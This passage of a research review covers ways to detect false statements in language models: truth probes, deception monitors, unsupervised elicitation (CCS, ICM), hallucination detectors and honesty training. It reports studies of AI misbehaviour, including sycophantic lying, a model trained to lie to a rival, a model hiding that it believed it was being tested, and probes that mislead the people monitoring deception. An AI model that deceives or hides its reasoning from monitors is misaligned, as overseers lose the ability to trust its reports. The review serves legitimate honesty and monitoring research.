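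| Counting among five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | Late layers, less clearly |
| One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late layers |
| Three arithmetic operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Late layers, weakly |

The performance of a probe fitted to counting in lists of two cities began to drop at lists of three, and its AUROC was only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe fitted to lists of five reached 0.82, so the model evidently had some information about which longer counts were right that the first probe didn't detect. In arithmetic, a probe fitted to two operations stayed below 0.65 on three.

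Longer tasks also have longer sentences, and the researchers can't rule out that length contributed. They tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

The best direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence, the best direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one without the question. Differently worded questions gave similar directions. Probes also transferred better from arithmetic to geography with the question, and one fitted to sums with two operations reached an AUROC of 0.96 on facts about cities. These probes may be detecting a more general representation of truth, but the model is about to answer at the position they read, so they could be detecting its upcoming answer instead.

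### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, asked how far truth directions extend beyond such facts. They wrote or adapted statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as a valid chain of inferences
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in Tolkien's story
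- ethical, such as telling a jury the correct information.

They then built two tests of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science questions, then asked them again with a message from a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the switch as a lie. In the other test, which they call *expectation-inverted*, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Since the user then expects falsehoods, they counted true statements as lies.

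| The probe's training data | Test data | AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | New items from the same set | Above 0.95 |
| Ordinary truths | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | Ordinary truths | About 0.28 |
| All sets together | Each set | Close to the best single probe |

Probes trained on any one of the five ordinary kinds also worked well on the other four. A probe trained only on labeled definitions can therefore detect many factual errors, which suggests that training identifies something broader than the subject of the labeled examples.

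The failure on expectation-inverted lying is partly due to how the test labels statements. It labels true statements as lies, so a probe that measured factual truth perfectly would have an AUROC near 0, while one that measured whether a statement met the user's expectations would have an AUROC near 1. The ordinary probes were not close to either value. The value of 0.28 has a similar explanation, since a probe trained on reversed labels should tend to rank ordinary truths in reverse.

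This also affects how to read the last row of the table, from which Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones. A probe that succeeds on all the sets has to score false statements higher when the prompt asks for a dishonest speaker, so it can't be measuring factual truth alone.

A model that changes its answer to agree with a user who has a doctorate may be sycophantic, or it may have treated the user's opinion as evidence. If the model now represents the new answer as true, the answer isn't a lie, and we shouldn't expect a truth probe to flag it.

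Post-training appears to make models represent sycophantic answers less like other falsehoods. In the base versions of two Llama models, probes trained on ordinary truths, excluding ethical ones, had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. After post-training, this fell to 0.62 in the 70B model and 0.59 in the 8B model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found that directions for plain facts survive post-training. However, a developer who relied on them to detect sycophantic lying would do worse on the post-trained model than on the base model.

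Ying and colleagues also found a better way to predict whether a probe will transfer. The ordinary angle between two probe directions explained 56% of the variation in transfer. Their alternative gives more weight to the directions in which the activations vary most:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where a and b are the two directions and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This explained 98%. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so two probes can point in very different directions and still rank sentences almost identically. The nearly perpendicular directions that Poulis and colleagues found don't by themselves prove that the model represents truth in two unrelated ways. Their tests of transfer, which showed sharp drops at some layers, are stronger evidence.

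### When the truth is also the expected answer

A deception monitor should work when the model is lying, but developers may have labelled data only from honest conversations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show how relying on such data can mislead them. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time.

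A probe fitted only to conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true bit. A developer who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

In the ally conversations, the true bit is always the answer that the game requires, so a probe can fit the labels perfectly by tracking either one. In the rival conversations, the two are opposites, so the first probe's AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is also an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer. The probe fitted only to affirmative sentences has the same flaw. Its examples include both labels, but the two possible rules agree on all of them.

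Refitting a probe for each new situation can be similarly misleading. Jayabahu ran the game on Llama 3.1 8B with 14 system prompts, leaving the model's weights unchanged. On one prompt, a newly fitted probe and a probe carried over from another prompt were both perfect with allies, but with rivals the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the carried-over probe had 0.986.

Jayabahu did not control for the number of examples, and the probe fitted to both kinds of conversation had about twice as many as a probe fitted to one kind. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may only be reading a copy of the input, which is much easier than detecting a lie about something the model learned in pretraining.

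A probe's training data may matter more than its type. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception on answers from models playing characters who reject facts. All eight were linear, and the biggest difference between them was their training data.

### Truth and what people commonly say

For most facts about cities, the true statement is also the common one, so a probe that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Egypt" could be measuring how familiar or plausible a sentence is. The random-weight test doesn't rule this out, because a model also learns from pretraining which statements are common.

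Old beliefs offer a way to separate the two. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined models playing people from earlier eras, using false claims that people of the time believed and claims that were false even by the standards of the time. The direction of a probe that distinguished these two groups was almost perpendicular to that of the truth probe. The model thus seems to represent what an era believed separately from what is true, although an angle alone is weak evidence, as Ying and colleagues' results suggest. According to the paper, its truth probe might also track likelihood or coherence instead of belief, especially on old beliefs that sound plausible.

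Popular misconceptions are a harder test. The internal measure in *The Confidence Manifold* did far better than asking the model on TruthfulQA, which tests such misconceptions. This supports the idea that activations contain information about more than a claim's popularity. But true and false answers to these questions can also differ in style, and a classifier trained on labelled examples could use that difference.

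Wen and colleagues observed switches between truth and plausibility during pretraining. Because they used prompts and not probes, it remains unclear whether the truth direction disappears when the model switches to plausibility or the model only stops relying on it.

### Information that a model may not use

Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions to test whether the model uses the information that a probe detects. They compared the probability of each correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Shifting the activations along a direction specific to one kind of truth improved the odds of the correct answer by about 5% on average. The general direction lowered them by about 7%, even though it was better at classifying statements across subjects.

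Both effects are small. The specific directions worked mainly by making wrong answers less probable, and they helped most when the model already gave the correct answer a much higher probability. They had almost no effect when the wrong answer was more probable, so this kind of steering would hardly help correct a strongly learned misconception.

The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of narrower directions, and that only the narrower ones influence the output. If so, the general direction could be useful for monitoring a model but not for correcting it. The general direction also included sycophancy, which has little to do with answering trivia, so a test on other kinds of question might give a different result. A model could also use the same information in a way that a simple shift doesn't reproduce.

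### Invented names, dates and citations

Most of these probes judge sentences that researchers wrote. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested probes on a model's own long answers, which mix true and false details. They had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet look up each name, date, citation or similar detail on the web and label it as supported or not. They trained probes to predict these labels from the model's activations as it wrote the answers.

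The table shows the share of invented details (wrong answers in the last two rows) that each method caught in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers set each cut-off so that the method wrongly flagged 10% of correct items. *Semantic entropy*, which uses no probe, measures how much the model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
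|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 55% | 86% | 95% |
| Mathematics problems | 40% | 69% | 65% |

The adapters are small sets of extra weights, trained together with the probe, that change the model's processing, so only the linear probe measures the original model. The linear probe detected many wrong answers in mathematics, although its training labels covered only invented details.

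At a cut-off with 10% false alarms, most of a probe's warnings can still be wrong. Suppose a long report contains 1,000 names and dates, and 100 of them are invented. The best probe would catch 72 of the invented ones but also flag 90 of the 900 real ones, so 90 of its 162 warnings would be wrong.

Errors in the labels also limit these figures. When the researchers planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, their labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. A person who checked 50 of the system's labels agreed with 84% of them.

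The probes are designed to detect things that don't exist, such as a made-up court case. In "The capital of France is Rome", both places exist and only the relation between them is false. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such errors, although the system sometimes labelled a whole phrase when it couldn't assign an error to one name.

A probe trained on one model's activations found errors in another model's text nearly as well as in its own model's text, with AUROCs usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of each other. The probe therefore can't depend entirely on an internal signal that a model produces while making something up. It may use the reading model's knowledge or features of the text itself. All the probes did better on text from smaller models, perhaps because larger models mention true details that a smaller one doesn't know.

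Obeso and colleagues also let a probe stop the model and replace its answer with "I don't know". On a set of difficult factual questions, the model without the probe answered about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe raised accuracy on the questions the model still answered, but meaningfully reducing false answers also removed about half of the correct ones. The researchers consider this too unreliable for practical use.

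### Monitoring in practice

AI developers have a further reason to read activations, which is that more of a model's reasoning may go unwritten as models improve, so people who read only the text could miss problems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks and towards safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months.

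Some newer tools translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and needs no truth labels. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the method helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

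Such a description can help an investigator find out what a model is treating as true, but not whether it is actually true. The training also doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

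## Methods that find falsehood without labels

The probes in the previous section learned from statements that researchers had labelled true or false. Such labels are hardest to get for questions that people can't answer reliably, which is where a detector would be most useful. Several methods therefore work without labels. But these methods can still use negative information from other sources, such as wrong answers that researchers include in the data, or a rule that two different answers can't both be right.

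### Contrast pairs

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). It looks for a truth direction using only the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. The researchers turn each yes-no question into a contrast pair:

- Is Paris the capital of France? Yes
- Is Paris the capital of France? No

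They record the model's activations at the end of both texts. From each "Yes" activation they subtract the average over all "Yes" texts, and they do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word. A linear probe then converts the two activations into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

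[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one. The second penalizes a probe that rules out neither text. The table shows four possible outputs for the Paris pair.

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

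The last two rows have the same loss, although the fourth probe denies that Paris is the capital. The loss can sort texts into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. That choice needs labels, but only enough to decide which group is true in each test set. They also describe a way to make this choice without labels, using statements joined by "and".

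Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with the cut-off adjusted so that both answers came up equally often, gave 67.2%, and a classifier trained on labels gave 83.7%. The researchers also put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but one model's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on that model stayed above 82%.

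One text in every pair is false by construction, so the probe trains on as many falsehoods as truths. But the pairs carry no information about the world, so anything CCS reveals about Paris must already be in the model's activations, and the pairs only help to locate it.

### Features more prominent than truth

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no property of a question can fit this pattern perfectly, though Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to fit it. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse for every other question. The two probabilities would always add up to one and the smaller would always be zero, so the loss would be zero.

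The proof shows that such a probe exists as a mathematical function, but not that a linear probe can compute it or that training would find it. That depends on which features stand out in the activations, so the researchers tested several.

Farquhar and colleagues had Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, judge whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS fell to 50%, and many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a supposed expert called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

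They also compared CCS with a simpler method, *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. PCA makes similar predictions, and one estimate they cite puts it at 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. The logical rule in the loss may therefore contribute little. Both methods find truth when it is the largest difference left after normalization.

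*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove such distractions by grouping similar pairs and normalizing each group separately. If all the "Banana" prompts fall into one group, the word can no longer distinguish prompts within that group. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tried this on some of their tests, and it didn't change their conclusions.

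Their main tests used more natural distractions. In school mathematics problems, they added a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They also tested political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Although the prompt was about whether each claim was correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exception was a group of methods that combined many PCA probes.

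### Labels that predict one another

*Internal coherence maximization* (ICM) replaces the probe with a search for a good set of labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a set D of unlabelled claims x₁, x₂, … and look for the labels y₁, y₂, … that maximize

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I(D).

P is the probability that a pretrained model assigns to a claim's label after reading the other claims with their labels. The sum is high when the labels follow one pattern the model recognizes. Labels that are all "true" would also be easy to predict, so I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both labelled true. The number α, initially 50, sets the balance between the sum and I(D).

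Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the researchers use an approximate search:

1. Give eight claims random labels. Suppose "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7" both come out true.
2. Pick another claim, such as "5 + 5 = 10", and give it the label that the model finds more probable.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score. Here that would probably make "5 + 5 = 8" false and "5 + 5 = 10" true.
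4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2, sometimes picking a claim that already has a label.

Unlike CCS, this method can identify which group is true. The word "true" appears many times in the pretraining data, so the model assigns a higher probability to "3 + 4 = 7 is true" than to "3 + 4 = 7 is false".

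The researchers then trained models on the labels they had found. The table compares their accuracy with that of models trained on the benchmarks' own labels or human labels. The Alpaca task is choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, and the last task is telling which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Trained on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
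| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per pair) |
| Author's gender | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

Human annotators guessed the author's gender correctly only 60% of the time, so their labels would have limited the model. The labels from the search were also more useful than equally accurate labels made by adding random errors to the correct ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that the search's labels better fit the model's understanding of each task.

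The method uses no labels, but its data include wrong answers that somebody wrote or generated, and its rule against contradictions uses them. The rest of the information it relies on comes from pretraining, so *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) calls the whole pipeline semi-supervised, even though the search is unsupervised. The pretraining text may also have included negative examples, such as fact-checks.

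### Where the search fails

Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible for the search. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the correct choice, but told the model only to pick the better poem. The search did no better than chance, because the model does not judge poems by whether they mention the sun. It would also do no better than chance on a fact that the model never learned.

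Human labels also gave better results on some hard tasks. The researchers started from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and used 5,000 comparisons to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during later training. On two difficult parts of a standard test, most reward models scored close to chance, but the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The assistant trained without human labels matched the one trained with them on average, but did worse on mathematics and coding.

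*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that much simpler methods work nearly as well. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. The examples presumably show the model what the task is. Feeding the model's answers back as new examples, with contradictions removed, closed 83% to 100% of the gap. But when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, models trained on correct labels gained about 10 points, while the label-free methods gained little or collapsed. The label-free methods only bring out what a model has already learned and can't teach it something new, as a large labelled set can.

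They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA result. The code used the correct labels to apply the rule against contradictions. Two answers to the same question had to share a label if they were both true or both false. For instance, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that isn't a capital, so the search had to label them all true or all false. If the model was sure that one was wrong, the rule made the other three false too. The leak may not explain much of the result, since Wen and colleagues found that accuracy fell only moderately without the rule. A bigger concern is that Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original results on the two other tasks they tried. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

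A coherent set of labels can also express the wrong idea. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, which have no correct label. According to their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the method that feeds answers back marked every liberal opinion as correct. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions. Adding four human labels where the model was least confident raised accuracy for Nigeria from roughly chance by more than 30 points. The coherence score fell at the same time, so the most coherent labels were not the most accurate. A widely shared misconception could pose the same problem, since the answers most people believe also form a pattern a model can predict.

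### Unlabelled answers from the model itself

A deployed chatbot produces a steady supply of answers, some true and some false. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, use such answers as training data without anyone checking them. They assume that the answers are a mixture in which a share π is false:

P(unlabelled) = (1 − π) · P(true) + π · P(false).

The researchers take the activations for all the answers, subtract the average, and find the directions along which the activations vary most. The simplest version uses one such direction, v, and gives an answer with activations f the score (f·v)². They treat answers with high scores as probably false, and train a classifier to separate them from the rest.

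This method relies on false answers lying further from the average than true ones. If all true answers sit at one point along v and all false answers sit 10 units away, the average lies closer to the larger group.

| Share of false answers | Score of a true answer | Score of a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 81 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 81 | 1 |

In this simplified case, the method works when false answers are rare, fails when they make up half of the answers, and labels true answers false and false answers true when most answers are false. It might still work in the last two cases if false answers were much more scattered than true ones. Du and colleagues expect a small to moderate share of false answers, which is reasonable for everyday questions but less so for difficult ones.

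The next table gives AUROCs for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA (conversation) | TyDi QA (reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| HaloScope | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

A classifier trained on labels reached 0.81 on TruthfulQA, only slightly higher than HaloScope's score. But the researchers did use some labels for HaloScope, choosing the layer, the number of directions and the cut-off with 100 checked question-answer pairs. A later method, *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025), relies more on labels, combining unlabelled answers with a small set labelled truthful or hallucinated.

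Other researchers make their own negative examples. One probe in *PARALLAX* (2026), a comparison of hallucination detectors, learns from how a model's activations differ between a response and an altered version of it. Nobody labels either response, but the alteration takes the place of a label.

### Disagreement between samples

A detector can also sample several answers to the same question from a model and check whether they agree. The negative information is again a rule of exclusivity. A person has only one birthday, so if a model gives three different ones, at least two are wrong.

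Semantic entropy, which the previous section used for comparison, groups the answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If five of ten answers name one city, three a second and two a third, H is 1.03. If all ten say that the capital of Australia is Canberra, H is 0. But if all ten say Sydney, H is also 0. A model that learned a common error from its training text may repeat it every time, and no number of extra samples will reveal it.

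Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, divide hallucinations into four types according to what goes wrong.

| Type | What goes wrong | Do repeated answers differ? | Share of errors on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | The model never learned the fact | Usually | 37.4% |
| Wrong knowledge | The model learned a false answer | Seldom | 47.6% |
| Context distraction | Words in the question call up the wrong association | Often not | 11.2% |
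| Unstable inference | The reasoning ends differently each time | Yes | 2.4% |

An example of context distraction is a question about a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but didn't play with the All-Stars. The answer is Rod Stewart, but the model picks Eric Clapton, who did play with them. This may be because the model associates the record label more strongly with Clapton.

The researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about scientists, after checking that it knew the relevant facts. Context distraction caused 57% of its errors. On these questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing, and SelfCheckGPT, another method that compares samples, had 0.59. On TriviaQA the two reached 0.71 and 0.75. Nearly half of the TriviaQA errors came from wrong knowledge, but over a third came from facts the model didn't know, and these methods are better at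 detecting errors of that kind.

The shares are only a rough guide, because Tong and colleagues sorted the errors partly by whether repeated answers agreed. Almost by definition, then, disagreement can't reveal wrong knowledge. They also note that activation-based detectors can miss a confident error, because the model may process it much like a correct answer.

The methods that detected more of these errors used negative information from other sources. One removed the most influential words from a question and measured how the model's preference changed. It scored 0.91 on the questions about scientists, but it used a classifier trained on answers labelled right or wrong. Another checked both candidate answers against the scientists' profiles and scored 0.93. Tong and colleagues consider such outside evidence the most direct test for wrong knowledge.

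### Detectors fitted only to true statements

A *one-class* detector learns what normal examples look like and flags anything unusual. One trained only on true statements is the closest practical counterpart to the detectors that Karbasi and colleagues proved can't work in general from positive examples alone.

For example, suppose a model's activations have one coordinate for truth and one for subject. Across the true training statements, the truth coordinate stays close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the subject coordinate varies widely. A false statement with a truth coordinate of −1 is then 20 standard deviations from the average, so a detector that measures distance in standard deviations will flag it without having seen a falsehood. But it will flag any other departure from the training set just as strongly. If every training sentence ended in a full stop, a true sentence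 ending in an exclamation mark might look as abnormal as a false one. Labelled falsehoods would show which difference matters.

*Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) describes a detector that receives a reference set of true statements and scans the activations of new statements for unusual patterns. The paper compares it with two classifiers trained on both true and false statements. One was trained on 989 true and 989 false statements about cities, the subject of the test, and the other on about 3,400 statements about other subjects, such as animals and inventions. Even if a good scan finds nothing unusual in a set of statements, the set could still contain falsehoods.

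Such comparisons appear to be rare. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) borrows ideas from research on recognizing unfamiliar inputs, and describes adapting the best of those methods as an open problem. Its detector measures how far a model's internal features are from the boundary between one output and another. A confident error could be as far from that boundary as a correct answer.

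Canavan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, because they varied the share of correct examples in the training set. CCS and PCA did significantly worse when every mathematics solution in it was correct than when the mixture was even. Normalization offers an incomplete explanation. If every solution is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so subtracting each group's average removes the difference in truth along with the difference in wording. But then a training set of only incorrect solutions should also fail, and both methods did as well on it as on the even mixture, or better. The result also doesn't show what happens when a method learns only from truths, since the "No" texts are false even when every solution is correct.

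They also tested whether methods could tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that used them had an AUROC above 0.75. The best result, 0.87, came from a probe trained instead on labelled true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger. This worked only in a 70-billion-parameter model. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the same kind of probe reached 0.67.

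## Honesty training with and without negative examples

Honesty training changes a model's answers, whereas most methods in the previous section only evaluate its statements. Developers can do this training with or without negative examples.

### Three training signals for one question

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" with 50% probability, "Canberra" with 30%, "I don't know" with 10%, and other cities with the remaining 10%. Developers can correct the model in three ways.

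| Signal | What the model trains on | Effect on "Sydney" | Effect on "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The answer "Canberra" | Loses probability to "Canberra" | The same |
| Preference | "Canberra" is better than "Sydney" | Loses ground to "Canberra" | No direct effect |
| Reward | The model's own answers, with scores | Costs points | Depends on the scoring |

*Imitation*, or supervised fine-tuning, applies the next-token loss to answers that developers have chosen. As in pretraining, nothing marks "Sydney" as false. Raising the probability of "Canberra" lowers that of both "Sydney" and "I don't know".

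*Preference training* uses pairs of answers, so it includes a negative example. A common method is *direct preference optimization* (DPO). For a question x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, its loss is

−ln σ(β ln[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β ln[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)]).

Here π is the probability that the model currently gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before this training, β sets the strength of the comparison, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start, the ratio π/π₀ is 1 for both answers and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 1, and training raises the probability of "Canberra" from 30% to 45% and lowers that of "Sydney" from 50% to 25%. The ratios are then 1.5 and 0.5, and the loss falls to −ln 0.75, or about 0.29.

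But the loss would be the same if "Canberra" fell to 15% and "Sydney" to about 8%, because the first ratio would still be three times the second. The lost probability would go to answers outside the pair, such as "Melbourne".

In *reward training*, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and a grader scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. Because the model writes the answers itself, the negative examples are errors it currently makes. For example, if the grader deducts a point for naming "Sydney" as Australia's capital but none for "I don't know", the model can improve its score by abstaining, even if it never produces "Canberra".

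### How large the penalty should be

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)λ.

This is above zero when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, a developer sets λ/(1 + λ) equal to t, which gives

λ = t/(1 − t).

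For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose this formula but mistakenly print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which would set the threshold at two thirds.

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, a guess can never score worse than abstaining. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers this way. It proposes that tests state in their instructions how confident a model should be before answering, so that the model can adapt to that threshold.

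The calculation assumes that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 95% sure of "Sydney" will answer "Sydney" even at t = 0.9. The penalty only lowers that model's score on a test, but repeated penalties in training can lower its confidence, though only on questions for which the grader has the correct answer.

### The signals compared on one benchmark

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, applied all three signals to Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark, each with up to 50 web pages. For one version of imitation, they sampled 256 answers to every training question. If all were wrong, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know".

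| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Imitating right answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Imitating right answers, or "I don't know" | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| DPO | 50.5% | 43.7% | 5.8% |
| Reward: right +1, anything else −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reward: right +1, "I don't know" 0, wrong −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Imitating right answers eliminated abstention and made wrong answers more common. The damage was greater when the model had no web pages to consult, with right answers falling from 40.1% to 28.9% and wrong ones rising from 44.5% to 71.1%. Wei and colleagues suggest that training on answers the model doesn't know encourages it to go beyond its knowledge. Gekhman and others had reported a related effect in 2024. As Kalai and colleagues summarize it, fine-tuning on new facts can lower hallucination rates at first but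 raise them later.

The last two rows differ only in the score for "I don't know". For each question, the training method samples a group of answers and favors those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group consists of "I don't know" and a false answer. If both score −1, the model learns nothing. If "I don't know" scores 0 instead, it becomes more probable. In a group with "I don't know" and a right answer, "I don't know" becomes less probable. The model therefore learns to abstain mainly on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

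DPO also used negative examples, with pairs that ranked "I don't know" above a false answer for questions the model couldn't answer, but the share of wrong answers didn't change. Its pairs came from a fixed set. When Wei and colleagues instead built new pairs from the updated model after each round, wrong answers fell to 29.5% by the third round, then rose to 33.9% in the fourth. Negative examples may help more when they match the model's current errors, but the methods also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the negative examples.

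The reward-trained model also abstained more appropriately on an unfamiliar subject, school mathematics. The model that had imitated "I don't know" abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved only 2.4%. The model trained with the three-level reward solved 84.6%, up from 83.0% before training, and its share of wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%.

Small changes to the reward affected the rates of both right and wrong answers. Giving half a point for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers to 15.8% but also reduced right ones to 50.5%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

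The accuracy of the grader mattered even more. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. This was probably because the rule rejected right answers worded in ways it didn't cover, which would have turned many truths into negative examples.

### A few hundred near misses

Reward training mixes right and wrong answers, which makes it hard to measure what the wrong ones add. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) separated the two by training one copy of a model to imitate right answers to multiple-choice questions and another to imitate wrong ones. To choose an answer, they took each option's log-probability under the first copy and subtracted its log-probability under the second.

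For the question "Which substance is a compound?", the right answer is "table salt" and a tempting wrong one is "salt water". The log-probabilities below are invented to show how the subtraction can help.

| Answer | Copy trained on right answers | Copy trained on wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table salt | −2.0 | −2.4 | 0.4 |
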